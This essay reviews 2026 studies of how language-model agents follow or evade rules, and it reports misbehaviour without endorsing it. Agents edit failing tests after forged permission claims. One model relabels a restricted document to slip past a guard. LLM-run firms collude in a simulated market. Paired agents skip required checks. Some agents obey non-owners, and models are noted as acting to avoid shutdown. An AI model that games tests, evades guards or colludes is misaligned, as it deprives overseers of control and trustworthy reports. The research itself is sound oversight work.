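Models find realistic rulebooks harder. *DeonticBench* (2026) tested eight general-purpose models and three coding models on statutes and policies. All of them struggled with the hardest problems, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. In the benchmark, a model can also translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver then draws the conclusion. A company could divide the work the same way and have a person check the translation before the rules take effect.

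Models do better with familiar social norms. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five models about short stories on littering, queueing and similar matters. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered more than 96% of the questions about written stories. The models did worse with comic strips and had difficulty with complex norms, such as a rule that people who fail to punish an offender deserve punishment themselves.

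### A false claim of permission

A model can understand a rule and still accept a bad reason for breaking it. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), a study prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, tested this with seven software repairs. Each program had a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agent could make the test pass by editing it, but its instructions prohibited this.

One group of agents received only the task. A second group also read that another agent had edited the test without consequences, and a third read that another agent's edit had been blocked and reversed. A fourth group received a false message that editing the test was permitted. This message was unauthenticated and came through a channel with lower priority than the instructions.

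Agents edited a test in 3 of 52 episodes with the false claim and in none of the 150 without it. The table breaks those 52 episodes down by model and set-up. The strict instructions explicitly put the tests outside the agent's scope. The alternative instructions came from an existing benchmark and told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test. "Open" tools let the agent run any command, which made editing easier.

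| Edits after a false claim | Strict instructions, limited tools | Strict instructions, open tools | Benchmark instructions, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

These groups are too small to rank the models. If an agent had a 35% chance of editing the test in each episode, seven episodes would pass without an edit about 5% of the time. Sol's two edits also do not establish that open tools caused the problem, because if tools made no difference, both edits would fall among the seven open-tool episodes about 23% of the time. Sol did treat the edit as a real option more often with open tools, in five episodes compared with one. Because no agent copied the other agent's edit even when it had gone unpunished, the study cannot show whether news of a punishment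 deters agents.

The models also differed in what they did instead of editing. Under the strict instructions, Fable rejected the claim because of its source and reported the problem to a human in all 13 episodes, while Gemini usually treated the claim as an attack and refused to continue. Under the benchmark's instructions, Fable never reported a false claim to a human. An agent that stops without reporting protects the test, but nobody learns that someone is faking approvals. A company should therefore tell its purchasing agent to report doubtful approvals as well as refuse them.

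Zhang also ran teams of three agents with a shared message board and no false claims. The agents usually checked one another's findings before acting on them. Teams that combined the three models recognised the impossible test in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sol agents. None of these teams included a deliberately dishonest agent, so it is still unclear whether agents would check a colleague's claim to have permission as carefully as they check its claims about code.

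*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a less controlled study in which agents had email accounts and wide access to computers for two weeks. Some of the agents complied with people who were not their owners.

A false claim does not count as permission under anyone's rules, but in Zhang's experiments only the model's own judgement prevented the edit. The next study adds guards that can block an action.

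### Prompts and guards compared

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), part of the POLIS research programme, compares written rules with guards in simulated workflows. An AI planner working for an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted document and needs a specialist to work on it, either inside Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The planner may send the document to Beta only after an approval or an authorised sanitisation, which removes the sensitive parts.

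Sending the document to Beta scores 10 points, and getting approval first scores 9. The inside route scores 10, 8, 5 or 2, so the temptation to break the rule varies. There are also four kinds of scenario:

- An inside specialist can do the job without any conflict.
- The outside route directly breaks the rule.
- The planner can first summarise, translate or relabel the document, and some of these changes make its visible label read "allowed" even though the original restriction still applies.
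- The document may leave after an authorised sanitisation.

Abdullah X combined these with six fields of work, including procurement, to make 96 scenarios. Each scenario was run on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, which gave 384 episodes for each of the six treatments in the main comparison. The whole study had 5,280 episodes. It used ordinary code, rather than another model, to determine whether a violation had occurred.

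| Treatment | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule in the prompt | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed rule plus the document's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that reads the current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that reads the provenance of authority | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

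The prompt in the first row mentioned no restriction on outside transfers, so the 46 violations there are hardly disobedience. They show how attractive the forbidden route was. The violation rate was 0% when the inside route paid 10 points and 20.8% when it paid 2.

The detailed prompt did better than the brief one, perhaps because it stated that summarising, translating or relabelling a document does not remove the restriction. It also told the planner to seek approval if it needed outside help. The version that added the document's original permission had seven violations, so a longer prompt is not necessarily safer.

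All 22 violations under the first guard came from the 96 episodes in which a change to the document could alter its label. DeepSeek accounted for 18 and Mistral for the other four. In one of these episodes, DeepSeek identified the outside route as blocked under the current policy, relabelled the document and then sent it to Beta. The guard checked the new label and let the document through. The second guard checked the original restriction and any later approval or authorised sanitisation instead of the label, and it allowed no violations in the same 96 scenarios.

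A purchasing company would have the same weakness if its gateway exempted "urgent repairs" from the 5,000-euro limit and let the agent choose the category. The agent could file the 8,000-euro machine as an urgent repair, and the gateway would allow the order even though the agent's authority had not changed.

### Two ways to reach zero

There were no violations with either the detailed prompt or the second guard. The planner never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed prompt, but it did in 51 episodes under the guard, which blocked every attempt. That is close to the 46 episodes with violations when there was no rule, which suggests that the guard affected which transfers went through more than which ones the planner proposed.

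A blocked planner kept control and could try something else. It then completed the task within the rule in 44 of the 51 episodes. Recovery was less reliable under the guard that read the label. That guard blocked an attempt in 32 episodes, and 8 of those still ended in a violation. For a purchasing agent, a refusal should therefore come with a legitimate next step, such as a request to the finance officer.

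The guard's zero also deserves more confidence than the prompt's. Zero violations in 384 episodes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so a company that handled 10,000 restricted documents a year might still leak up to about 100. The prompt's result rests only on this statistical evidence, while the guard's also follows from its code, provided that its record of authority is correct and every transfer passes through it. In a further test that reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, violations under the detailed prompt rose to 1.7%, while the guard that checked provenance still let none through.

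The detailed prompt and the guard that reads labels differed in both information and enforcement, so these results do not prove that a prompt is better than such a guard. The planner read in the detailed prompt that relabelling makes no difference, while the instructions for the guard disclosed that it checks the visible policy. Abdullah X therefore compares whole arrangements and proposes varying the information and the enforcement separately. Of the three agents in the workflow, only the planner is a language model that makes choices. The task ends as soon as a capable specialist receives it, so the study contains no negotiation or collusion between agents.

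### Does it matter whether an agent knows its limit?

In a separate POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity. The system never granted a request above 30 units, but only some of the agents knew this. Among agents that needed less than 30, knowing the limit made requests for exactly 30 more common. They rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when each agent pursued its own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when each pursued the group's total welfare. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needs brought both figures to zero.

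The effect is small, but it suggests that announcing a spending limit might cause some purchases that should cost 4,000 euros to drift towards 5,000. Hiding the limit would lead the agent to propose orders that the gateway refuses, so it seems better to state the limit and add that it is not a target.

Telling agents to serve the group did not always help. With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the shared capacity at 99.7% efficiency when each pursued its own payoff, but at 82.5% when all pursued total welfare. Some agents reasoned that the group's interest justified asking for more than their own task needed. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

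### Sanctions in a simulated market

Guards suit acts that software can recognise before they happen. Collusion between firms usually becomes visible only as a pattern, so Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions instead in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*. They used a version of the adapted electronic institution from Pierucci and colleagues' companion paper. In their Cournot market, two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly choose how much to produce of two products, and the price falls as their combined output rises.

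The firms can collude without exchanging a word if each gives up one product to the other. Suppose the price of each product is 100 dollars minus the number of units on sale. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other, and earns

23.3² + 13.3² ≈ 722 dollars a round.

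If each has one product to itself, it makes 30 units and earns 30 × 30 = 900 dollars. The price rises from about 63 dollars to 70, so customers pay for the extra profit.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, every prompt included a prohibition on coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, a program checked the market's public record for signs of collusion and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. It did not change the quantities the firms chose, except that a suspended firm had to produce nothing.

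| | No rule | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average level for two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average level for two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. It seemed to reduce it among the Grok firms, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the prohibition than without it. Sanctions reduced the average level of collusion for all six pairings of models, including three in which the firms ran on different models.

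### Was it the fines or the notices?

The fines were large enough that they should deter collusion even if much of it went undetected. In the example above, dividing the market gains a firm 178 dollars a round. The lowest fine in the study took 35% of a round's profit, which is 315 dollars out of 900. Under the rule that detection probability times penalty must be at least the gain, that fine deters collusion if the chance of detection is at least 178/315, or about 57%. For the next fine, 75% of profit, a chance of about 26% is enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

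But the same firms also received a notice every round. It showed whether they were under review, what penalties they had paid and how many more clean rounds they needed for relief, and it advised them to spread production across both products. The written prohibition contained no such feedback. A firm that followed the notice's advice would look less collusive even if the fines had no effect on it.

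The main comparison cannot separate these explanations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they varied features of the penalties in a smaller experiment while choosing the final settings, but they do not report the results. A direct test would need two more groups, one with notices but no fines and one with fines but no advice. If the notices alone produced most of the effect, a company could get much of the benefit by giving its agents regular, specific feedback on their compliance.

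The study's measure of success makes the question harder. The detector looks for specialisation and market concentration, the notices advise firms to avoid them, and the collusion score is calculated from them. Firms could therefore learn to lower their score without competing much harder. The highest excess specialisation in each run fell by 80% on average, but the firms' total profit fell by only 16%, and fines may account for part of that fall. The study would support its conclusion better if it also reported what customers paid.

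*Sticky Collusion* (2026) examined how far collusion spreads in agents running on GPT-6-Luna that had to check a log before accepting a verdict. Pairs that had already been colluding to skip this check accepted 50 of 60 verdicts, while fresh agents accepted 5 of 60. Yet the colluding agents told an auditor that the log had not arrived rather than cover for their partners, and they rarely accepted work they had been told might be wrong. These tests were exploratory and used a single model, but they suggest that auditors should question agents directly as well as inspect their records.

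### Agents in government roles

The broadest claim about authority structures comes from a weaker experiment, reported in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026). Agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a court under three stylised systems, labelled "communist", "socialist" and "federal", which divided authority and oversight differently. None was meant to represent a real country. Another language model read the transcripts and looked for corruption and other abuses.

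With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge found a governance failure in 10% of runs under the socialist template, 40% under the communist one and 80% under the federal one. With GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 30%, 87.5% and 75%. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, unless the model's failure rate is already at its maximum.

The argument depends heavily on that condition. Qwen3.5-4b reached 100% in every system on all three measures, including severe corruption, so its results can't show whether structure has an effect. Under the socialist template, the failure rate ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for three of the Qwen models. That gap is larger than the differences between systems for either Claude or GPT-5 Mini. Qwen3.5-4b is a small model, and the much more capable Claude had some of the lowest rates, which fits poorly with Vedanta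 S P and Kumaraguru's suggestion that highly capable models can overwhelm weak constraints.

The judging adds further doubt. On a sample of 200 transcript segments, human readers agreed with 82% of the judge's accusations, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that the humans considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are, if anything, slightly too low. That may hold for segments, but a whole run counts as a failure if a single segment meets the threshold. The study had around 150 segments per run. If the judge wrongly flagged even 0.5% of innocent segments at that threshold, then

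1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

of entirely innocent runs would count as failures.

Each combination of model and system had only 8 to 12 runs. The systems also differed in their number of agents, their institutions and their economic rules, so the experiment cannot show which feature reduced abuse. The study reports no results from tests that would have switched individual safeguards on and off. It justifies testing an agent inside the structure where it will work, but gives a company little guidance on which structure to choose.

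### Why a written rule worked in one study and failed in another

A detailed prompt eliminated violations in the POLIS study, but a written prohibition barely affected the simulated market. No experiment has isolated the reason, but differences between the two rules probably contributed.

The POLIS rule forbids sending the document to Beta without approval, an act that the planner can recognise before it chooses. In the market, no single quantity amounts to collusion, because even honest competitors specialise to some extent, each making more of the product that it can produce cheaply. A firm that makes 26 units of one product and 8 of the other may be dividing the market or responding to its costs, and the prohibition contains no number that would distinguish the two.

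The experiments also differ in how much the model loses by obeying. A POLIS planner that asks for approval scores 9 points instead of 10. A firm that stops dividing the market loses about a fifth of its profit in the example above, and it cannot be sure that its rival will stop too. Its prompt also includes an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and even the prohibition includes one to choose quantities that maximise its own profit. Every round, the model has to choose again how to reconcile this definite goal with a vague restriction.

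Rewriting the market rule with a number, such as a minimum of 10 units of each product per firm, would test this explanation. If collusion then fell without any fines, vagueness would have been the main problem. For the purchasing agent, "get approval for any order above 5,000 euros" resembles the POLIS rule, while "treat suppliers fairly" resembles the market rule. The company can reasonably put the approval rule in the prompt as well as in the gateway. For the fairness rule, it would need to review orders over several months.

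| | Written rule | Guard | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it affects | What the agent proposes | Whether a proposal takes effect | What the agent chooses after a penalty or warning |
| Best result | No attempts in 384 episodes | No violations, despite attempts in 51 of 384 episodes | Severe collusion down from 50% to 5.6% |
| Worst result | More collusion between GPT-5 Mini firms | 22 violations after changes to labels | Severe collusion remained in 5 of 90 runs |
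| What it depends on | A rule the model can apply to a single choice | A correct record of authority and control of every route | Detection, and an agent that responds to losses or advice |

The three methods can support one another. A clear rule reduces the number of proposals a guard has to block, and a guard catches those the rule fails to prevent. Sanctions are most useful for patterns that neither can identify in a single action.

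### What older models cannot show

Most of the models in the POLIS and market studies date from 2025, so the results are poor estimates of how often current models break rules, and they could be too high or too low. A newer model may follow instructions more faithfully, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it was given a false claim of permission, but it may also be better at finding loopholes. In a smaller POLIS test of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got around the label-reading guard in 25% of episodes, although it was one of the more expensive models in the study.

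Some findings depend less on which model is tested. A guard that relies on a label the agent can change is flawed whichever model uses it, and only how often the flaw will be abused is uncertain. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) likewise finds that rules about communication and the order of moves can change what a group of agents does, even when their preferences and payoffs stay the same. It regards such simulations as demonstrations that are easy to run and as a source of hypotheses about which rules matter.

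These experiments also leave out much of what a purchasing agent would encounter. A POLIS episode lasts at most six actions, while a real purchase may take days and involve suppliers with their own aims. But the 5,280 episodes cost only about three dollars in model fees, so a company could afford to run thousands of test purchases through its own gateway and rules, and repeat them every time it changes the model.

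## Which assumptions fail when the actor is not human?

When the actor is a language-model agent, the assumptions that cause the most trouble are that it is a single individual and that it has intentions, because some theories use these assumptions to define their terms. When other assumptions fail, a theory's concepts still apply, but the usual means of enforcing its rules are lost. In deontic logic, for example, the duty to record each order means the same thing whether or not the purchasing agent minds a fine. But agency law defines actual authority by what the representative reasonably believed, so if software has no beliefs in the legal sense, it is unclear whether it can have actual authority.

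| Assumption about the actor | Theories that rely on it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| It fears sanctions | Norm-governed systems with penalties; agency law's remedies | Enforcement |
| It is one persisting individual | Hohfeld's positions; sanctions and reputation | The concept, if the agent itself holds the position |
| It can tell an order from other text | Simon's employment model; agency law | Enforcement |
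| It fills gaps sensibly and does not search for loopholes | Incomplete contracts; implied authority | Enforcement of a rule's purpose |
| It can answer for its acts | Delegation of responsibility; directed duties | Part of the concept |
| It has intentions and loyalty | Agency law; criminal law | The concept |

### Fear of sanctions

Legal theorists explain obedience in two main ways, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) applies both to AI. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system take an "internal point of view", using rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct even when nobody would punish a breach. John Austin went further than Holmes and equated legal duty with exposure to punishment, so on his theory an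 actor beyond punishment has no legal duties.

Penalties work on people through their bodies, assets and feelings, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent has none of these in the conventional sense. Kolt's earlier *Governing AI Agents* adds that agents do not value money or personal freedom by default. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who concluded that sanctions will deter robots only if the robots' algorithms include sanctions when calculating risk and reward.

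*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic, because agents already adapt to costs and obstacles. If old hardware makes a tool slow, an agent may move the work to the cloud. A legal penalty could have a similar effect if it hinders the agent's goal and the agent knows about it. A month's suspension from a supplier's catalogue would hinder a purchasing agent, whereas a fine that the company pays might not. But the evidence is mixed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which blocking crimes worked whatever the agents were disposed to do, while sanctions did not change the sanctioned agent's behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* also warns that an agent may apologise and promise to improve without improving. A company should therefore judge a sanction by the agent's later orders.

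Developers could build sensitivity to sanctions into agents, but Kolt doubts that they would want to if it lost them business. He also doubts that people could disable agents much more capable than themselves. The alternative is to penalise the people who run the agent. They fear fines, but the agent acts too fast for them to supervise everything it does, and punishing them affects the agent only when they change its software, instructions or permissions.

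### One individual or many copies?

A sanction has to reach whoever committed the breach, and a Hohfeldian duty needs a holder. *How to Count AIs* shows how hard it can be to identify the violator or the duty holder. In its fictional example, set in 2030, a man lets an AI model improve his home internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent chose to use the contractor's network.

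The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI actor with stable, coherent goals. A company can establish thin identity for its own agents by giving each a separate credential and recording who runs it. Thick identity is harder to establish. Suppose Betty misbehaves and the authorities always punish her identical twin, Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment will not deter her. If both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and the authorities would have to punish both. Similarly, suspending one purchasing agent achieves little if a new copy continues the same task with a new credential.

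The right unit to treat as the actor could be a conversation, a model or a group of agents with a common goal. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers set during training), partly because models sometimes act to avoid being shut down. According to *How to Count AIs*, this policy will not have the desired effect if the goals belong to individual conversations rather than to the model.

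*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, cryptographic keys and a link to a responsible human. The scheme addresses operators who build a good reputation with one model and then secretly substitute another. But an innocent update also changes a model's fingerprint, and two copies of the same model share one. The scheme can therefore identify software and its owner without showing which agents pursue the same goal.

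A company can attach a permission to a role or a credential, so the permission can stay in place when the model changes. Trust based on the old model's past behaviour applies less well to a new one, so the company should test the new model before giving it the same spending limit.

### Orders and other text

A buyer who reads "order 400 chairs" in a supplier's brochure knows that the sentence is not an instruction from their employer. Language models do not make this distinction reliably. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency advises treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and warns that the problem may never be fully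 solved.

Developers often label each piece of text with its source, such as "user" or "tool". But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label.

Telephone engineers solved a similar problem by separating commands from voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that older networks carried both on the same line, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. A standard adopted in the 1980s moved the commands to another channel, and whistling stopped working. A gateway that accepts approvals only from the approval system works similarly, although the agent may still be fooled by a forged approval and waste time on an order that the gateway will refuse.

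The separation cannot be complete, because a supplier's quotation rightly influences what the agent does next. The CaMeL system comes closer by fixing the flow of actions and data from the user's trusted request, so that untrusted text cannot change it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that it solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A purchasing agent with this restriction would have difficulty with plans that depend on what it finds, such as choosing a new supplier after reading that the usual one is out of stock.

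### Gaps and loopholes

Rules written for people can be short because their readers share an idea of what the rules are for and do not try every way around them. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, imagines an AI system given all the world's laws and financial information, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find new kinds of loophole, including some that people would never notice.

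A human buyer who cannot get approval for the 8,000-euro machine might think of leasing it for 400 euros a month, which keeps every payment below the limit. He would probably realise that the finance officer would object. A language model may know this too, but the greater danger is the scale of its search. If a company has 40 purchasing rules, software can check all 780 pairs and 9,880 triples of them for loopholes.

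One fix is to give the agent a goal it can finish. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) argues that accountability should normally rest on "satisficing" (meeting an adequate standard). If a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes, nobody can reasonably complain when it takes 25. A company could likewise ask its agent for three quotations and a price within 5% of the lowest, instead of the lowest lawful price anywhere. The agent would then have less reason to look for loopholes. But somebody has to set the thresholds for price, quality and delivery time, decide what happens when they conflict, and revise them as conditions change.

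Kolt considers a more ambitious repair, designing agents that take Hart's internal point of view and respect the spirit of a rule as well as its wording. It is an open question whether anyone can build them. Agents often score well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to track, so an agent could pass a test of commitment to the law without being committed to it.

### Can an agent answer for its acts?

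An AI agent can explain what it did, but it cannot bear all the consequences. Cranefield and Oren review work on accountability in several disciplines and describe a three-phase process in which one party gives an account of its conduct, the other questions that account, and the questioner then judges the conduct. The judgment may lead to a sanction, and it may also require the first party to correct the error, pay compensation or prevent a repetition.

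Much of this process works without guilt or fear. In one invented example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because it ran into an obstacle missing from its map. A human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow a survey only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator changes the threshold to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the supplies. Nobody punishes the robot, because it followed its rules.

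To give such an account, an agent has to keep a record of the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results, which Cranefield and Oren call a "trace". A language model's own statement of its reasons is a weak substitute. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites research in which models gave plausible reasoning for conclusions that depended on something else, such as the framing of the prompt. A log of tool calls is a more reliable record of what happened but does not show why. If the company has closed the session in which the agent placed an order, a new session can only reconstruct the reasons from the log.

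Earlier research on multi-agent systems avoided some of these difficulties by restricting what agents could be accountable for. Under a protocol by Baldoni and colleagues, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it can specify the resources it needs before accepting. Cranefield and Oren think this suits similar agents with a common view of their task, but not an open system where the parties may disagree about the facts or the rules. Language models can handle open-ended discussion better than older agents could, but a fluent explanation can mislead the person judging it. Any compensation still has to come from the people or company behind the agent.

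### Intention and loyalty

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI agent traditionally cannot be held responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge. If an AI purchasing agent registers a fictitious supplier and pays it without anyone in the company knowing, a prosecutor may find no one who intended a fraud.

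Possible reforms include a wider legal definition of intent and a "functional equivalence" between AI and human actors, so that the law would treat an agent's conduct as it treats similar conduct by a person. But a wider definition might also cover users who were merely careless. The drawback of functional equivalence is that similar conduct may have different causes, since a model can reproduce a pattern from its training that looks like a plan.

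Loyalty is a related problem. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" but may also try to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim is scored, so the balance between them depends on the agent's instructions and training. The article also reports an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between products, papers and films from written descriptions. The models preferred descriptions written by language models more often than human raters did. A purchasing agent with this preference would favour suppliers that use AI to write their catalogues, even without a commission.

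The company can look for such biases by rewording product descriptions and checking whether the agent's choices change. This test is enough for Holmström's model, which does not require a motive. But it will find only the biases that somebody has thought to look for, and it does not settle whether the agent is loyal in the legal sense.

### Can an optimising system respond to norms?

Sarma makes a more general objection, from February 2026, to treating language models as actors that norms can govern. A rule, in Sarma's terms, specifies what to avoid, whereas a norm also applies to situations that nobody foresaw. "Do not place orders above 5,000 euros" is a rule, and "assert nothing without sufficient evidence" is a norm. The argument concerns models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings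 as a single score, and training adjusts the first model to score higher. The argument has five premises:

1. An actor governed by norms treats some boundaries as absolute, so no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
2. It also has an alarm that halts its processing when it is about to cross one. The alarm must work without reasoning, because faulty reasoning cannot reliably detect its own faults.
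3. In a model trained this way, the maximisation of a score determines every step.
4. A single score makes all values tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the model will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
5. A maximiser always produces its highest-scoring output, so it never halts because continuing would be wrong.

Sarma concludes that such models cannot be governed by norms, however much developers improve or enlarge them.

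The third premise is the weakest. Training uses the score to set the model's weights, but a deployed model calculates its next word from those weights and the preceding text. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* puts it, "In deployment the reward is gone". Sarma accepts that evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, but that brains work by their own mechanisms and do not constantly maximise it. Training might likewise have selected mechanisms in a language model that do something other than maximise a score. Sarma replies that evolution does not determine every change in a brain, but Sarma does not show that maximisation determines every change in a trained model.

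The fourth premise does not follow from the use of a single score either. Suppose engineers score a thousand programs and keep the best, which contains the instruction "if the amount exceeds 5,000, stop". The engineers used a score to choose the program, but the program itself makes no trade-offs. Even a true maximiser will stay within a boundary if the competing rewards are limited. If accuracy is worth 100 points and satisfaction at most 99, no amount of satisfaction makes up for an inaccuracy. Sarma would call this a strong preference rather than a boundary, but the system would behave as if the boundary were absolute.

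Sarma's examples show that trained boundaries often give way. Users have persuaded models to drop their refusals, and models agree with false statements to please people. This is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it does not prove that training could never produce a firmer boundary.

The fifth premise also depends on what counts as the system. A gateway that blocks every order above 5,000 euros stops the action at a boundary, whatever the model has calculated. Sarma calls such filters "external management" because the alarm has to be part of the actor's own design. But Sarma allows that an institution could meet the conditions, and leaves open whether adding non-optimising components could produce a suitable alarm. A company might therefore be governed by norms even if its purchasing agent is not. The gateway handles only the cases on its list, so people would still have to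 judge whether the agent treats suppliers fairly. Sarma warns that reviewers under time pressure start to check only superficial features, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

### Controls outside the agent

Pierucci and colleagues instead aim to make compliance the agent's best option, so that safety does not depend on what a model has internalised. Their institutions operate while the agents run, and specify who may act, what monitors can observe, which acts are penalised and how reviewers examine the evidence.

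This is a convincing reply to Sarma where the institution can block an act, but where the scheme relies on rewards and penalties, it again assumes that the agent responds to them. If Sarma were right that language models are pure maximisers, this part of the scheme might work rather well, provided that the penalties affected whatever the models maximise.

*In Search of Machine Normativity*, from November 2026, questions whether earlier research defines norms suitably. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems usually say a norm has emerged when a certain share of the agents, from 35% to 100% depending on the study, have adopted a behaviour through a mechanism specified in advance. This definition is reasonable for agents the researchers built themselves. With a language model, the mechanism may be unknown, so the definition could miss norms that arise in an unexpected way.

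The article proposes three tests, based on behaviour alone, for whether a pattern counts as a norm. Do the agents behave alike? Does the pattern disappear when they can no longer affect anything that matters to one another, or did pressure from one another maintain it in the past? Do different groups in similar conditions settle on different patterns? In one experiment, pairs from a population of 24 language-model agents scored points for choosing the same name for an object. The population converged on a single name, which varied between runs, so the result counts as a norm. In another experiment, a model often gave up a correct answer after reading several identical wrong ones attributed to other participants. This does not count as a norm, because those participants were only text and could not react to the model.

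If all of a company's purchasing agents stopped bargaining with one supplier, these tests could help show whether the agents were holding one another to the habit or each reacting separately to the supplier's fixed prices. But the objection applies to norms that emerge from interaction, not to rulebooks such as those written in eFLINT, where the duty to record orders exists because the company adopted it, even if every agent ignores it.

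### How far does the comparison with corporations go?

An actor does not have to be a human individual to have legal duties. A corporation has no body or feelings, but it can own property, make contracts and be sued. It remains the same legal person when its staff change, and courts can attribute its employees' knowledge and intentions to it. Fines can deter it because its owners and managers care about its money.

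The comparison with corporations is limited because the people inside a corporation can understand what it is doing and can be punished. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee, and it can also hold Walmart liable if its managers were at fault. *How to Count AIs* argues that holding only the human principal liable would leave a gap when an AI agent causes harm that no careful person could have prevented. The law also relies on people to run corporations, and Delaware requires directors to be natural persons. Copying an agent is far easier than setting up a corporation.

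The article's remedy is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold property, and every act in its name would need a digital certificate. Agents in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others might waste its money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would eventually fail, and those that survived would be stable targets for sanctions. This argument assumes that agents want resources to pursue their goals and that competition removes badly run A-corps before they do serious harm.

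An ordinary purchasing agent needs an A-corp less, since the company that uses the agent can already make contracts and pay damages. The company might even escape debts it would otherwise owe by transferring the agent to an A-corp with little money, unless the law required the A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance.
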